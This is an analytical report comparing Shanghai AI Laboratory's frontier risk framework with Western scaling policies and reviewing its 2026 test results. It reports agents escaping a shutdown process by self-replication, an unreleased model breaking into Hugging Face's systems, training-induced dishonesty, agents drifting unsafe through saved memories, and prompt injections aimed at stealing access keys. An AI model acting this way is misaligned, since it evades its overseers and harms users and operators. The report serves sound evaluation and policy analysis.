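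Anthropic, OpenAI and the laboratory all worry about a model that lets someone with modest training do biological weapons work that now takes an expert, but they measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline in the Shanghai framework's companion is what attackers can already get, used alongside its fixed red lines.

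Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best model that anyone can download today, and 5% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, which are OpenAI's baseline, but only 25% more likely than with the best downloadable model. A developer that wanted to release the new model would prefer the second comparison, but a fixed baseline prevents it from relying on that comparison alone.

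Both frameworks have a heading for AI research, but they cover different risks under it. The laboratory's domain of "uncontrolled AI research and development" concerns a model that secretly works against its developers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would apply even to a loyal model. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so the doubled pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The laboratory's loss-of-control tests do not measure this.

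Western developers differ on whether to track persuasion as a risk. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but dropped it from its list in April 2025. Framework 1.0 included it that July, two months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own framework, which it dates to 22 September 2025. Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not persuasion. On this subject, the laboratory is closer to Google DeepMind than OpenAI or Anthropic is.

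Western developers worry about a common list of risks, most of which the Shanghai framework includes. Their thresholds differ, so the laboratory had no shared set to copy.

### A promise and a template

Western scaling policies differ from the Shanghai framework mainly in that they commit the companies that adopt them. This would be true even if every threshold were identical. Suppose two companies release models that can write exploits for a waterworks' computers. If the first company's scaling policy required it to withhold such a model, journalists, employees and customers could accuse it of breaking its word. They couldn't accuse the second company of this if it had only read the Shanghai framework and thought it sensible.

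The laboratory's own assessments, most recently the one by Liu and colleagues, do not commit anyone to act on the results. None of the models in the July 2025 assessment crossed a red line, so nobody had to decide whether to stop.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic then dropped this commitment, reasoning that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends to all developers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if others don't, but it has added some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing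 the same.

The argument is serious, though nearly any company could use it to excuse nearly anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic has also issued four further versions since February, and a company that can revise a promise every few weeks is not very tightly bound by it, even if each revision is an improvement.

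Critics have said similar things about OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the April 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it didn't specify how good the safeguards had to be.

The best evidence that these policies can affect the companies that write them came in August 2026. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads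 stayed frozen until they could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI gave up too much for its response to have been only for appearances, but it is hard to say how much of that response the Preparedness Framework caused. A break-in at another company would have alarmed OpenAI's managers even without a written policy. At the Critical threshold, the framework told OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI worked out those controls in the weeks after the break-in, when it was already supposed to be meeting the standard. By November it had released two models that it graded as Critical for cyber, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

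That sequence of partial suspension, stronger safeguards, another evaluation and release is close to what the Shanghai framework prescribes for its red zone, though OpenAI presumably did not have the Shanghai document in mind. The two frameworks are similar enough in structure that a company following one can carry out most of the other.

Western companies have some legal safety obligations, but these add only limited force to their scaling policies. Anthropic addresses the definitions in California's law on safety frameworks in separate compliance documents and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company may therefore still be complying with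 the law if it breaks its most ambitious promises.

The Western policies have also moved towards the Shanghai model. The right-hand column of Anthropic's table is a template for the industry, and Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. METR's sample framework is also a template, and METR gave up its copyright so that anyone could use the text. Unlike a single company's promise, a template can set the same requirements for every competitor. But an institution would have to enforce them, and neither the laboratory nor METR has the power to do so.

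### How the Western policies score

The scaling policies that make the Shanghai framework look weak by comparison may not be good themselves. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, under the same four headings as SaferAI's own framework, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would score only 52%.

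The most common failures were serious. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of yet.

SaferAI wrote the criteria for these grades and had already published its own view of what a framework should contain, so a company with a different but workable approach would lose marks. The study also graded documents from 2025, so it does not cover Anthropic's third version or Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The scores rate the text of each policy, not how safe the company is. OpenAI, for example, would get no credit for stopping a training run that its policy did not clearly require it to stop.

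Nobody appears to have published a comparable grade for the Shanghai framework. The twelve policies SaferAI graded all came from companies. The three common failures give a rough idea of how the framework might score. It would probably lose marks on tolerable risk because its method ends in a holistic judgement without a stated figure. It would do better than most on pausing because the red zone explicitly calls for suspension, though a strict grader would ask which test result puts a model in that zone. Its score on unknown risks is harder to guess. Sorting dangers by source may prompt a developer to look beyond the usual list, but it is not a method for finding new ones.

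Governance would be hard to grade because the Shanghai framework is a template. A company policy can name the committee that approves a release, which lets a grader check whether the committee is independent of the team that built the model, but a template can only say that there should be such a committee. Any score for the framework would therefore describe the best policy a company could get by adopting it word for word, and a company that adopted it loosely might end up with a much weaker policy.

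### A copy, or a Chinese approach?

The claim that the framework is a copy has considerable support. American companies and METR had the idea of thresholds with responses fixed in advance nearly two years earlier. Most of the framework's risk domains come from them, and its grades of risk work much like the High and Critical levels that American companies use. Even the companion document on open weights relies on the kind of retraining test that OpenAI's researchers had already carried out.

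The framework is better described as an adaptation than a copy, because it doesn't closely resemble any one Western policy. Its stages follow an ISO standard that the Western companies follow only loosely. Its red lines come from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists, and the term "threat source" comes from computer security. Its thresholds don't match any single company's. Unlike OpenAI's policy, it covers persuasion and doesn't include AI self-improvement in OpenAI's sense. Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies can also be called adaptations, since they too came after Anthropic's.

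The evidence is weaker for the claim that the framework is a distinct Chinese approach. Its most obviously home-grown element is the AI-45° principle, but the zones would work the same way without it. The red lines, zones and internal committees are the kind of risk controls a Western bank might use. The framework also includes little of what distinguishes official Chinese AI policy, such as the registration of models that could sway public opinion.

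Two features do partly reflect the framework's Chinese setting. The first is its intended audience. American companies wrote their own policies and outsiders then compared them, while in China a state-backed institute and a small non-profit wrote a text for developers before most of them had one. That order suits a country where companies are used to taking guidance from institutions close to the state, although METR's sample shows that an American organisation can do the same. The second is the attention to open weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so their policies aim to prevent the weights from being stolen. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the companion's lower thresholds and staged releases respond to that practice. These measures would be just as useful to an American company that published its weights.

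## The 2026 assessments: what changed when newer models were tested

In July 2025, the laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, but developers soon replaced many of them. For the February 2026 assessment, Liu and colleagues tested models available by the end of January and reported new results in five of the original seven areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. They also tried countermeasures in most of these areas.

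Their list has thirteen models, eight from Chinese developers and five from American ones. It includes GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, along with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7. No test covers the whole list. The laboratory ran ten models through the main hacking and persuasion tests and eleven through the tests of agents' memory, but only four through the new deception test. The self-replication results come from 21 older models and settings, none of them on the list.

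### Cyber offence: simple flaws and longer attacks

PACEbench is the laboratory's collection of simulated hacking targets. Version 2.0 has 32 targets, 17 of them new. An AI agent with ordinary hacking tools has to find a known flaw in real software, break in, and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. It gets five attempts at each target and needs to succeed only once.

| Kind of target | Number | Best score |
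|---|---|---|
| One machine with one flaw | 17 | 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Several machines, usually including some without flaws | 7 | 37% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2) |
| Machines the agent must break into one after another | 5 | 13% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max) |
| A flawed machine behind a firewall | 3 | 33% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, MiniMax-M2.1) |

The laboratory combines the four scores into one, giving slightly more weight to the middle two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280, and Grok 4 came last with 0.012. Some of the scores must include partial credit, because a model cannot score 13% on five targets through full successes alone.

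Models did fairly well on common flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. They did much worse when the laboratory added machines without flaws, because agents wasted steps on them. A good score on a single target was therefore a poor guide to performance on a real network. The hardest chain had three flaws spread over two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine, but no model finished the attack. In the waterworks example, such a model might write the gang's exploit but would probably not get from the first computer to the pumps.

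The firewall results are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of the three firewalls and call this a "clear capability ceiling", but their table gives three models a score of 0.333, which looks like one firewall out of three. A summary on the laboratory's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, contains both versions. It also says that only reasoning models succeeded, although MiniMax-M2.1, one of the three, is a "standard" model in the laboratory's list. If the text is right, Claude's overall score falls to about 0.27. The discrepancy matters beyond the ranking because getting past a working defence is the kind of ability that a yellow line for cyber offence might track.

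The proposed countermeasure makes the target more secure without changing the model. In the RvB ("Red Team vs. Blue Team") method, one AI agent attacks a web application and reports each flaw it finds, and a second agent uses the report to patch the code. After five rounds, 90% of the repairs stopped the attack and left the service working. In the laboratory's comparison, agents that cooperated instead of competing took the service down in up to 60% of cases. The competing agents caused no outages and processed about 18% less text, which makes them cheaper to run.

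This result is useful to defenders who have the source code. A water company usually doesn't have it for the equipment it buys, so it would depend on its suppliers for patches. In E-T-C terms, RvB makes the deployment environment safer without reducing the model's enabling capability.

### Persuasion between models

The 2025 assessment included conversations between models and people. Liu and colleagues only summarise those conversations, and their new results all come from conversations between models.

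In the attitude reversal test, a model tries to change the opinion of another model that plays a voter. Any shift in the intended direction counts as a success. The ten models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In the voting manipulation test, they tried to change a decision and succeeded 65% to 94% of the time.

The two tests rank the models very differently. ByteDance's Doubao ranked last at changing attitudes but first at changing votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes and ranked seventh on votes. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If a developer wanted to set a yellow line for persuasion, its choice between these tests would largely determine which models crossed it.

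The high success rates may also owe more to how easily the listening models give way than to how persuasive the tested models are. Liu and colleagues attribute the rates partly to a "compliance-obedience bias", which they say arises because developers train models to please their users. A model that changes a chatbot's opinion 99% of the time might do far worse with a stubborn person.

To make models harder to persuade, the laboratory trained two older Qwen models to hold their position. It used 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which it added reasoning that showed how people resist persuasion. The average shift in opinion fell by 62% in the smaller model, from 3.56 to 1.34, and by 49% in the larger one, from 3.29 to 1.68. Neither model got worse at programming or science questions. Those tests don't show whether the models would still accept a good argument, and rewarding them for sticking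 to an opinion might well make them worse at that.

This training could help an agent that negotiates on behalf of a customer. It does little to prevent the large-scale manipulation that the framework treats as a red line, because it doesn't make the manipulating models less persuasive, and nobody can train the public this way.

### How a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest

The earlier deception tests measured whether models were dishonest. The new one tests how an honest model might become dishonest through emergent misalignment, in which training on wrong answers in one narrow subject makes a model dishonest in others.

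The laboratory trained four open-weight models on flawed mathematics, code or medical advice. It then measured their honesty with the MASK test, which takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. For example, a model that has said a product is faulty might deny it when told to write as the manufacturer's press officer. All four models became more dishonest after the training. Subtle errors increased dishonesty about as much as glaring ones, and in some cases more.

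Models can also become dishonest without anyone planting wrong answers in their training data. In another experiment, the laboratory trained models on conversations rated highly by simulated users. When those users were biased, the models learned to tell them what they wanted to hear and became more dishonest in general.

Even when flawed medical answers made up only 1% of the training data, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

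However, Liu and colleagues measure these rises from the original models, before any extra training. Even clean training data can make a model behave worse, so some of the rise may not come from the 1%. The experiment included a control group trained only on clean data, which would show whether this happened, but the discussion gives no result for it.

The report proposes data cleaning as the countermeasure. Dishonesty fell as the share of bad data dropped from 50% to 1%, but it remained substantial. Cleaning "is effective" according to the report's change log but insufficient according to the experiment's caption, which fits the results better.

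### Agents that get worse with experience

The laboratory uses "misevolution" to describe how an agent gradually changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools, even though no one retrains the model. For example, a customer service agent might save highly rated conversations and consult them in similar cases. If refunds earn good ratings, the agent might start offering them to customers who never asked for one and aren't entitled to one.

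The laboratory gave eleven models 40 cases of this kind, each with a record of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each response was unsafe. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the eleven models.

| Field | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
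| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The reminder to put safety first isn't enough, and in sales it made Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS slightly worse. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memories. That suggests developers can prevent the problem. However, a model that refused every request would get the same score, and the laboratory doesn't report how many tasks each model completed.

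The laboratory wrote the misleading records itself, so the cases show how easily such records can sway an agent but not how often agents build them up in ordinary work. Each field also seems to have only ten cases, so a single response moves a model's score by ten points.

Tools bring a similar risk. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a small program for one task, saved it, and later had the chance to reuse it for a more sensitive task. Between 24% and 56% of the outcomes were unsafe, depending on the model. In another 371 cases, the agent looked for software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a project with malicious code planted in it. The models used the project 82% to 95% of the time.

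In tests with downloaded code, a warning to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate from 86% to 3%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 3% and GPT-5.2's from 84% to 21%. These models could apparently recognise malicious code but didn't check for it until told to. Liu and colleagues conclude that reminders give only "superficial" protection, which is too pessimistic about some models in this case. Kimi K2 still failed 87% of the time with the warning, and Doubao 83%, so a company would have to test the warning on its own model before relying on it.

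#### A social network for agents

The laboratory also watched OpenClaw agents in a less artificial setting, Moltbook, a social network where such agents post and comment. OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into an agent on its user's computer, where it can run commands, manage files and browse the web. Each agent keeps its basic instructions in a "SOUL" file that it can rewrite, so it might pick up bad habits from other agents and write them into that file.

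After 48 hours on Moltbook, four open models seemed to resist prompt injections better than before. These are instructions hidden in a web page for an AI agent to find and obey. The laboratory tested the models with 30 of them. Some of the pages imitated a bank or a patient portal and tried to get the agent to hand over its access keys. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B and from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek V3.2. It fell by one for each of the other two models, which could easily be chance.

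The result depends heavily on what the agents read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety awareness and 12 were about attacks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people had steered the forum towards these subjects. An agent that spends two days reading warnings about fraud may well become more careful, but a forum full of tips on evading supervision could make it less careful.

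The experiment also tested all four models with a SOUL file that one of them, MiniMax-M2.1, had rewritten. For the other three, it therefore shows whether MiniMax's instructions helped, not how their own experience changed them. The attack test left out at least five other places where agents saved what they had learned, including log files and program code.

### Self-replication under threat of termination

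In the new self-replication scenario, an agent runs as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. An automatic process keeps shutting down copies of the service to free up resources. The agent's task is to keep the service available. Starting more copies in the same place doesn't work, because the process shuts those down too. The agent has to detect this and set up a separate installation that the process doesn't affect.

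Of the 21 models and settings, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs, but only seven completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. In a more typical failure, the agent kept adding copies to the original installation, and they kept disappearing.

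Liu and colleagues describe the scenario in terms of survival, which makes it sound more alarming than it is. The agent's instructions require it to "take appropriate measures" to keep the service running, so it is arguably obeying them when it starts a new installation. The IDAIS red line prohibits copying without human approval, and an operator who gave these instructions has come close to approving it. The agent also starts its copy from a stored software package on the same cluster, so it doesn't have to steal model weights or break into an outside machine.

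The excess copies are the more worrying result. An agent that uses far more of a shared system's resources than its job requires can disrupt other services even if it isn't trying to preserve itself. The laboratory does not test any countermeasures in this area.

### No zones, and three missing areas

The February 2026 assessment does not place any model in a green, yellow or red zone. Liu and colleagues conclude that "current risks are manageable" and that the threat from advanced autonomous cyberattacks remains low, while AI45Lab calls the models' abilities in persuasion and in exploiting software flaws "concerning". The framework requires stronger safeguards and authorisation for models in the yellow zone but sets no requirements for abilities described as "concerning", so a company using the framework could not tell from this report whether it could deploy GLM-4.7.

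Leaving out the zones is defensible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not have brought out everything the models can do, and that benchmark scores are often used in place of studies of how much a model helps a real attacker. Given those limits, confidently rating a model green might have misled people more than assigning no zone. But without zones, the laboratory has completed the framework's third stage, risk analysis, and not the fourth.

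Biological risks, chemical risks and collusion between agents appear only in an overview of the framework's tests, with no new results. The omission of biology is the most serious because models were improving quickly in that area. The first monitoring report from Concordia AI's platform, for the third quarter of 2025, found that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were better than human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory protocols. Shanghai AI Laboratory treats this skill as the bottleneck for biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting in the laboratory.

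### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform fills part of this gap. It covers biological risks, chemical risks, cyber offence and loss of control, but not persuasion.

In each domain, a model gets a capability score and a safety score from a set of benchmarks. For cyber offence, the capability tests cover knowledge of attacks, exploiting flaws, and capture-the-flag exercises. Safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks, tricks for getting around its safeguards. For loss of control, the platform uses honesty under pressure as an early warning sign. The risk index combines the two scores, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in 2025 despite being among the most capable.

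A hypothetical index could multiply a model's capability score by the percentage of safety tests it fails. A model that scores 90 on capability and fails 5% of the tests would get 4.5, while a weaker model that scores 60 and fails 40% would get 24. If a new version of the first model still scored 90 but failed 20% of the tests, its index would quadruple to 18.

The framework judges a model's enabling capability without additional safeguards. An index that gives credit for safeguards could therefore be low for a model that has already crossed a yellow line on capability. A low index is especially misleading for an open-weight model, because the refusals that lower it are what an attacker would remove first. The indices still help show which developers protect their models well, but they don't replace the framework's zone classification.

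The first report found that the highest index so far had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. That measure cannot fall, so the increases show that the riskiest models got riskier, not that a typical model did. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's indices rose and then fell in three of the four domains. Safeguards varied widely between models. On one test of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

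Concordia AI's headline of 12 August 2026 was much more dramatic: "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". It doesn't identify the threshold, the models or the domains, or connect the threshold to the framework's yellow lines, so the headline alone doesn't show that any model has entered the framework's yellow or red zone.

Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than four weeks earlier. If that version added tests or changed how the index is calculated, this could also explain some of the severalfold rise. Scoring last year's models on version 2.0 would show whether their indices rise too.

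### Did the models change, or the tests?

The laboratory's two assessments raise the same question. In most areas, it changed the models and the tests together.

| Area | Models | Test | What the comparison with July 2025 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | New | About half the targets are new | Little, because the test got harder |
| Persuasion | New | Apparently the same | Possibly some increase |
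| Deception | Four open models | New | Nothing directly; it answers a different question |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | New | New | Nothing directly |
| Self-replication | Old | New scenario | How much the scenario matters |

According to the report's change log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-replication result rose from 0% to 70% when the laboratory introduced a threat of termination. The model was the same, so the whole difference came from the test. If the laboratory had tried the new scenario only on a newer Claude model, the same jump would have looked like a dangerous new ability.

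Liu and colleagues say that recent reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier generations, but their figures only modestly support this. The ten new models shifted opinions by 3.9 points on average. In the separate experiment on training the listener, eight older models shifted the two untrained Qwen models by averages of 3.6 and 3.3. The two experiments may have used different listeners, so even this small difference is uncertain. The change also varies by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.2 scored 2.7, no better than OpenAI's older o4-mini.

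Tests that stay fixed while the models change are better evidence. On CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the best score on Concordia AI's platform rose from 25 to 40 in the year to late 2025. On a test of exploiting software flaws, it rose from 55 to 92. AISI also found improvement over a longer period. In 2023, models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

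Newer models were therefore almost certainly more capable at cyber offence in the laboratory's second assessment than those in its first, though the size of the increase can't be determined from its own scores. For deception and loss of control, it is unclear whether newer models are more dangerous or evaluators have found better ways to make them misbehave.

### After February 2026

The February assessment quickly became outdated. Liu and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks nearly three times as long as those in February. The laboratory updated its tests more slowly. In June 2026, version 1.5 was still the newest assessment on AI45Lab's publications page.

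By then, Z.AI had replaced GLM-4.7, which scored 0.166 on PACEbench, with GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the new model as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. It also reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

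Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested in January posed a low risk and could not carry out a long attack on their own. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fifteen American state attorneys general then wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure and isolated, according to Last Week in AI. The assessment of low risk was fair for those models, but it is weak evidence about the ones developers were running by August.

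More recent tests of chemical and biological misuse exist, but they use different methods. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the American security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the rate was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, twenty attempts would give about a 69% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its scores easier to compare over time than those from public benchmarks.

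State-linked institutions in China also run tests. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers a new round by CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. ChinAI also recommends an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, on how China regulates frontier AI. The regulations don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time.

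## Whether companies adopted the framework

Chinese regulations do not require regular red teaming, so the framework affects a company only if the company adopts it voluntarily. The clearest case so far is DeepSeek, which published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that takes its red lines from Framework 2.0. By the next day, the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Z.AI helped write the open-weight companion. Neither company has shown that the framework changed a decision about releasing a model.

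### Five steps towards adoption

People say a company has "adopted" a framework whether it cites the framework or holds back a finished model because of it. The table separates the two because citing a framework can take an afternoon, while holding back a model may cost the company millions.

| Step | What would show it | Who had taken it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the framework | A reference in a company document | DeepSeek, Z.AI |
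| Helping to write a version | Named contributors | Z.AI |
| Publishing a policy modelled on it | Rules for the company's own models that use the framework's lines or method | DeepSeek, in part |
| Letting it decide a release | A model that the company delayed, restricted or changed because of a result | No confirmed case |
| Submitting to outside checks | A test whose findings the company cannot alter | DeepSeek, for one model |

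A company can take these steps in any order. DeepSeek, for example, commissioned an outside test before it published a policy. The laboratory tested models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, but that doesn't count as a step by those companies, because the laboratory didn't need their agreement to test models they sell or give away.

### Promises up to 2025

Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI signed later.

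A larger group of 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that China's AI Industry Alliance published that December. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says they closely mirror the Seoul commitments. The title of Singer (2025), *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reflects how the pledge looked from abroad. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the pledge with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this version.

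According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, so their silence is firmer evidence of inaction than it would be for work that outsiders may not see, such as research on dangerous capabilities.

This is weaker evidence about the Shanghai framework, which was then about three months old. The original domestic pledge came seven months before Framework 1.0, so signing it is not evidence that a company adopted the framework. Framework 1.0 gave signatories a Chinese template for a safety policy, so they could no longer claim that they did not know how to write one.

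A Chinese company that wants to look responsible can follow domestic guidance other than the Shanghai framework. CAICT, the research academy behind the AI Industry Alliance, set out its own practice framework for industry in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), dated January 2026, which draws on CAICT's earlier work from 2022 and 2024. The TC260 framework has more official weight than either CAICT's or Shanghai AI Laboratory's.

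### The laboratory's own models

The laboratory builds models, so it could have been the first developer to use the framework. It published the SafeWork-R1 technical report in the same month as Framework 1.0. The report's scores don't show whether the model can write an exploit or find the mistake in a dangerous laboratory protocol, so nobody could use them to place SafeWork-R1 in a green, yellow or red zone.

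The evidence does not show that the laboratory ignored its own framework. SafeWork-R1 came out too early to be a fair test, and the laboratory may have run further checks without publishing them. It is unclear whether the laboratory has put any later model through all six stages before release. To settle this, it would have to publish a model's zone in each area and name the person or board that approved the release.

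The laboratory is asking companies to accept delays that could drive away customers. Companies would find it easier to agree if the laboratory had accepted such a delay itself, and it has less to lose than they do because it doesn't depend on sales.

### Z.AI and the staged release of GLM-5.3

Three Z.AI employees, Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang, are named contributors to the open-weight companion, alongside five people from Concordia AI, so someone at the company has worked through the red lines in detail. But Tse and colleagues wrote the companion for open-weight developers in general, and it does not commit Z.AI to anything. As a Seoul signatory, Z.AI had promised a framework for its own models. The companion could serve as the basis for one, but Z.AI would still have to say that it applies these rules to GLM and which test results would stop a release.

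In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, roughly as the companion recommends for a model in the yellow zone. This is weak evidence that Z.AI was following the framework, because Framework 2.0 had come out only a month earlier and the companion did not come out until November.

Drafts of the companion may have influenced Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on open-weight risk management in Paris in 2026 and another on governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and Tse and colleagues thank the participants of both. Z.AI's contributors could easily have been discussing staged release with Concordia AI in the weeks before GLM-5.3. Z.AI could also have released the model in stages for its own reasons, and its staff could then have written the practice into the companion.

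Several such reasons are plausible. A company that first offers a model as a hosted service can charge for it before anyone can download it for free. Developers may also have been nervous that August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Government policy was unsettled too, which gave developers who expected new rules a reason to be careful. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called both for open source and for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Tech Policy Press concluded in mid-August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

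Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is consistent with the framework, but it isn't evidence that the framework influenced the company's decisions. Better evidence would be a pre-release test result and a statement that Z.AI would otherwise have published the weights immediately.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek posted the twelve-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website's transparency page on the evening of 3 December 2026. Readers immediately asked whether the company was about to give up open release. The next day the news site Guancha noticed that the document was gone, and its article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) ("DeepSeek states for the first time when it will not open-source") relied on copies that other people had saved.

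DeepSeek may have withdrawn the file because the company wanted to correct it, disliked the reaction, or faced an objection from an official. The reason matters for whether the policy binds anyone. Critics can hold a company to a policy on its website, but if they quote one it has taken down, the company can reply that the text was never final.

The fullest account of DeepSeek's policy is Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"). The policy reaffirms DeepSeek's commitment to open weights but requires separate approval for downloads and hosted services, so DeepSeek may offer a model on its own servers and still decide not to publish the weights.

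#### Four areas and three questions

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For weapons, it tests whether a model makes them easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large populations, or a few people whose decisions have major effects. Including the second group is sensible, because misleading one central banker could do more damage than misleading a million shoppers. Loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves.

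In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu Xiaojie, a journalist at the business news outlet Yicai, explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release") that a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to poses a different problem from one that is both able and inclined to deceive.

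#### Three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that other people have released, and gives it a tier in each area.

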